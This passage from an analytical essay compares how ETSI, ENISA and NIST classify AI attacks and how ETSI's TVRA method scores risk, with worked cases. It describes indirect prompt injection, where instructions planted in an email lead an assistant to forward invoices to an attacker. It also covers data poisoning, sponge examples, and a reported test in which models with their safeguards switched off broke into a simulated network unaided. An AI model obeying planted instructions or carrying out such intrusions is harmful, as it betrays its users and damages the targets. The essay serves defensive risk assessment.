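| Poisoned training data | "Learn" | Nefarious activity: data poisoning | Predictive AI: poisoning |
| Indirect prompt injection | Partly "do" | Nefarious activity, but no suitable entry | Generative AI: indirect prompt injection |
| Cloned-voice fraud | AI as threat agent; masquerade | Malicious use, outside the list of 74 threats | No place, but the Cyber AI Profile covers it |
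| Accidental failure on bulldogs | No place, because there is no threat agent | Unintentional damage: unrepresentative data | No place, because there is no attacker |

All three schemes cover poisoning, but none covers all four cases. Only ETSI's includes the voice fraud in its main model, and only ENISA's includes the accident. NIST covers accidental failures in its AI Risk Management Framework instead.

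The email attack is an *indirect prompt injection*. A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from the rest. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in an email, document or web page that the model will read, without interacting with the model directly. NIST calls the ability to plant such text "resource control".

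Neither the report nor the 2025 specification mentions prompt injection. The closest match is "do", because the attacker controls an input but not the model. However, ETSI defines evasion by its incorrect output. An assistant that forwards the right invoices to the address in an attacker's instructions has carried out those instructions correctly, and its mistake was to obey the attacker.

"Reveal" doesn't fit either, although the attacker is after information. ETSI limits the term to information about the model and its training data, which doesn't cover the invoices. ETSI's class of outsiders does fit, since anyone who can email the user can influence the assistant's inputs.

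Like prompt injection, "sponge examples" fall outside "do". *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study of AI standards written for ENISA, describes them as inputs designed to make a model spend so long computing that other users can't get answers. The output may be correct, but it arrives too late. ETSI could cover both attacks by defining "do" as making a model behave in a way its owner does not want.

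The 2022 report understandably omits prompt injection, since it came out before the term was in use. The omission is harder to excuse in the 2025 specification. NIST had described indirect prompt injection in January 2024, in the previous edition of its taxonomy, but ETSI reprinted its own account of "do, learn or reveal" unchanged. The specification is therefore a reasonable introduction to attacks on classifiers and other predictive models, but a poor guide to attacks on AI assistants. Anyone securing an assistant will also need NIST's taxonomy.

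### Links between the three bodies

The reference lists of the report and the 2025 specification include nothing from ENISA or NIST, but the report has an indirect link to ENISA's work. It refers readers to ETSI's report on mitigation (GR SAI 005), which drew on ENISA's 2020 landscape. ETSI was also one of six observers of the working group that supported that landscape, along with bodies such as Europol and the European Defence Agency.

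ENISA based its terms on those of several organisations, including ETSI and NIST, because it decided that new terminology would only duplicate existing work. It consulted the work of ETSI's group when it drew up its AI lifecycle, and in its conclusions it called that work "highly important" because standards bodies had not yet studied AI security widely. Both ENISA and ETSI cite Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for machine learning, which may explain some of the similarities between them.

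ENISA's and ETSI's work is most closely linked through the people involved. Scott Cadzow, who wrote ENISA's 2023 study with two others, became chair of ETSI's committee on AI security nine months after it was published. His co-author Stephan Brunessaux, of Airbus, was in ENISA's working group in 2020. The study's comments on ETSI are therefore well informed but not fully independent.

### What ENISA's 2023 study says about terminology

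Bezombes and colleagues describe ETSI's group as a "pre-standardisation" body, meaning that it explores problems before anyone writes formal standards for them. They list the report among the group's publications and name it as one of several documents, including two ISO/IEC standards and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, that attempt to define AI. They complain that standards bodies have no shared understanding of what AI is, and so of where their standards apply, but they do not say which definition is best.

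They also found little consistency across the field. One survey they cite identified more than 250 documents on AI standards, and they thought it had probably missed many others. They warn that without common terms, "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other".

Data poisoning illustrates this risk. Bezombes and colleagues point out that software quality standards already include measures against "data manipulation", which can help against poisoning. But those standards don't use the word "poisoning", so an AI developer who searches for it may conclude that no guidance exists.

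The ontology classifies poisoning as information corruption, which can help here by showing a security team that its existing protections against corruption are relevant. The study calls for this kind of connection but does not credit the report with making it. ETSI could do the same for prompt injection by relating it to older attacks in which a program treats data as commands.

The study's first recommendation is that all organisations should use harmonised AI terminology for cybersecurity, including a taxonomy of AI-specific attacks. This came 14 months after ETSI published a report meant to align the terms, which suggests that the report had not done so. Bezombes and colleagues do not say which body should lead the work.

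ETSI has since acted on part of this advice by making the ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI a formal basis of the 2025 specification. The shared vocabulary helps people agree on what they mean by AI, but not on how to name or sort attacks. For now, a security team that works with all three bodies' documents has to match their attack names and categories itself, as the table above does on a small scale.

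## How AI changes the calculation of risk

ETSI's main claim about risk is that attackers' use of AI makes attacks more likely but each attack no more harmful. The company in the cloned-voice fraud would have lost the same amount to a human mimic, but far more criminals can run a program than do a convincing impression. ETSI even calls the impact of an attack "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack".

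ETSI gives little evidence for this. It cites a 2019 Forrester report in which 86% of cybersecurity decision makers were concerned about attackers using AI, but this figure measures concern rather than actual attacks. Better support comes from *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's NCSC. The agency judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

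### AI inside the system

According to ETSI GR SAI 001, installing AI in an organisation's own system does not change the impact of a failure if the system does the same job as it would without AI. The impact changes if the AI changes what the system does, or if the business comes to depend on the AI.

Suppose a bank uses AI to flag suspicious payments. The impact of a failure can stay low or medium if staff could do the work almost as well, but it is high if the bank has closed that department and lets the AI approve payments alone. ETSI warns that such effects may not be obvious at first, and the bank may not discover how dependent it is until it needs someone who can still do the work.

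ETSI also lists questions for a business to ask, including how badly an AI failure would harm its finances, legal protection and reputation, how far down the supply chain the effects would reach, and whether it has a plan for working without a compromised AI component. These are useful questions, and an organisation can answer them without any knowledge of machine learning.

ETSI is vaguer about how embedded AI affects likelihood. It says that embedded AI can worsen every factor in the likelihood score and sets out to explain how, but it mostly describes the jobs AI might do and doesn't suggest any scores.

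### How TVRA scores a risk

TVRA defines risk as a product:

Risk = likelihood × impact

Both numbers run from 1 to 3. An impact of 1 means little damage, 2 means damage too serious to ignore, and 3 means a threat to the basis of the business.

Likelihood takes more work. In the 2025 edition of TVRA, ETSI tells the analyst to begin by adding up five scores for what the attack requires:

- time, from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months;
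- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts;
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets;
- opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access, or 999 if the attacker can never have access for long enough;
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several bespoke ones.

The total is the attack potential. A high total means the attack is hard to carry out and therefore less likely. Totals up to 9 are "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and above 24 "beyond high".

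The analyst then rates the attacker's motivation and capability, which together give a threat level from "negligible" to "critical". A final table combines the threat level with the attack potential to give one of five likelihood grades. These grades correspond to only three numbers, because "very unlikely" and "unlikely" both count as 1, and "likely" and "very likely" both count as 3.

A risk of 1 or 2 is minor, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical. ETSI says minor risks have no primary need for countermeasures, while critical ones should have the highest priority.

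### A worked case

A hypothetical attacker wants to break into a parcel company's customer database. The attack would take an expert a month. It would require an ordinary laptop, less than a day's access, and a network plan that the company shares only with its contractors. The attacker is moderately interested and has modest resources, which makes the threat level moderate. The company rates the impact as 2.

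The table below shows the scores for the attack without AI and with an AI that does the work in a day for somebody with no expertise. The last column gives the scores if the same AI counts as bespoke equipment.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI as bespoke equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
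| Attack potential | 14 (moderate) | 4 (basic) | 11 (enhanced basic) |
| Likelihood | 2 (possible) | 3 (very likely) | 3 (likely) |
| Impact | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk | 4 (major) | 6 (critical) | 6 (critical) |

These numbers illustrate ETSI's claim. The impact stays at 2, but AI raises the likelihood, which turns a major risk into a critical one.

The last column follows a rule in the 2025 edition. ETSI says analysts should treat the work of developing training data for an AI, and applying it to the target, as bespoke even if the software runs on standard equipment. The rule doesn't change the risk here, but it would with a less capable AI. Suppose the AI only cuts the time to a week (1) and the expertise needed from expert to proficient (3). With standard equipment the total is 8 and the risk is 6, but with bespoke equipment the total is 15 and the risk is still 4, the same as without AI.

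Whether an attacker's AI counts as standard or bespoke equipment should depend on how the attacker gets it. ETSI's *CYBER; Methods and protocols; Part 1* (2022), the edition of TVRA current when the report came out, defines standard equipment as anything readily available, such as an internet download, and bespoke equipment as specially made, restricted or very expensive. A model that the attacker has trained for this one job is therefore bespoke. ETSI's rule suits today's AI less well than that of a few years ago, because a general-purpose model that anyone can rent is standard and the attacker needs no training data to use it.

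### Many attacks on one target

TVRA's score for *intensity* is a reason to doubt ETSI's claim about impact. The analyst adds this score to the impact, up to a maximum of 3: 0 for a single attack, 1 for a moderate number and 2 for a heavy barrage. Attackers can raise the intensity by attacking from many places at once or by leaving less time between attacks, and software makes both easier.

If the attacker uses AI to launch many attacks on the parcel company, the impact rises from 2 to 3. With a likelihood of 3, the risk is 9, the highest possible score. AI has raised the impact as well as the likelihood, which ETSI says is unlikely.

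The January 2022 edition of ETSI's TVRA, published in the same month as the report, already included the intensity rule, with the same scores.

ETSI could reply that it meant the impact of one successful attack. This is partly supported by the report, where ETSI also writes that "the impact of individual threats is unlikely to change" while the scale of attacks may increase dramatically. ETSI has in mind criminals who attack indiscriminately. If they send a faked message to a thousand companies, each company faces one attack, with an intensity score of 0. The total harm to society rises without raising any single company's impact score.

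TVRA treats repeated attacks on the same company as separate only if the company has time to recover between them, and an automated attacker need not allow that. Without time to recover, the analyst has to use the higher impact, whatever one attack would have done alone. Recent experience suggests this matters. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. It also reports that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and their attacks cheaper to run.

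Even for a single attack, calling the impact "immutable" is too strong. ETSI acknowledges in the report that AI may make it much harder to respond to an attack or repair the damage in time. Ransomware that reaches every computer before anyone notices does more harm than ransomware that someone stops at the third computer. It would be safer to say that AI rarely changes the worst harm one attack could do to a given asset. In TVRA, ETSI says only that impact is "mostly immutable".

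### Where the risk chapter went

The 2025 specification has no chapter on risk, but it still refers readers to clause 5 for more detail on risk management. Clause 5 now covers the threat landscape. It repeats the claim about likelihood and impact but gives no method for calculating either.

Some of the missing material is in TVRA. ETSI's change log for TVRA has an April 2022 entry, three months after the report, for extending the role of AI in the metrics. The resulting changes appeared in the February 2025 edition, along with two annexes on AI.

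Annex J, on using AI for attack and analysis, mostly repeats the report, including the list of places AI can take in a system and "do, learn or reveal". It also repeats the claim that AI is unlikely to change the impact of a successful attack, so the same document now contains both that claim and the intensity rule. ETSI adds that the labels on a data set are assets too, because an attacker can use them to learn what the data means. It suggests that analysts use AI, for example to search databases of known vulnerabilities for weaknesses in their own systems.

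Annex K, on applying TVRA to AI systems, is a single paragraph advising analysts to consider how an AI's behaviour may change. Neither annex assigns any scores. Neither the annexes nor the specification include the report's rule about dependence on installed AI or its questions for businesses, so readers still need the 2022 report for those.

ETSI's note under the table of motivation levels changes the calculation most. It allows the analyst to assume that motivation is "very high" in a fully automated attack, including one driven by AI, because the software's sole purpose is to attack the system. In the parcel company's case, this raises the threat level from moderate to severe. The original 14-point attack then becomes "likely" and the risk rises to 6, even if AI doesn't reduce the time or expertise the attack requires.

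Treating an automated attack as highly motivated is a doubtful shortcut. The method includes motivation because a determined attacker keeps trying and is hard to deter. An automated attack may also keep going for as long as somebody pays for it, but trying a thousand companies in turn does not show a particular interest in any of them. ETSI partly acknowledges the problem by adding that the intent to develop such an attack can have any level of motivation. An analyst would do better to rate the motivation of the person behind the software and record the automation under intensity.

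### The AI Security Institute's test

ETSI's claim that AI makes attacks more likely now has strong experimental support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. It had no planted way in, so the models had to find and exploit their own route without human help.

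GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

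The test is most relevant to TVRA's scores for time and expertise. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which would score 0 for time, and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The expertise score should also fall sharply because nobody helped the models, although someone still has to set one up and give it a target. The worked case, with both scores cut to 0, is therefore no longer far-fetched.

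Equipment is harder to score. The price suggests a standard tool, but a model without its safeguards is not readily available to the public, which suggests a bespoke one. The test provides little evidence about opportunity, because the models had extra access and nobody was there to shut them out. It provides none about impact, because the network was a simulation that no business depended on. The test suggests that intensity deserves attention, because a hundred attempts would cost about $5,000 if every run cost as little as the quickest.

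A score can also go out of date quickly, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors shows. An analyst who assessed this network by Sol's abilities would have rated an attack by AI far less likely than it now is. TVRA requires analysts to review their conclusions after any change outside the system, such as an improved attack, and the release of a more capable model should count as such a change.

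For protection that takes years to replace, ETSI has a separate rule that overrides the scores. The risk is critical if

X + Y + T > Z

where X is how long the asset must stay secure, Y is how long it will take to replace the current protection, T is how long people will need to develop trust in the replacement, and Z is how long it will take somebody to break the current protection. ETSI took the rule from its work on quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption, but it tells analysts to apply it in all cases.

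AI could shorten Z, the time attackers would need to break the present encryption. Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and needs two years to replace its encryption and one to trust the new system, a total of 13. If Z is 15 years, the risk is not critical under the rule. If AI reduces Z to 12, the risk is already critical, even though nobody can yet carry out the attack.
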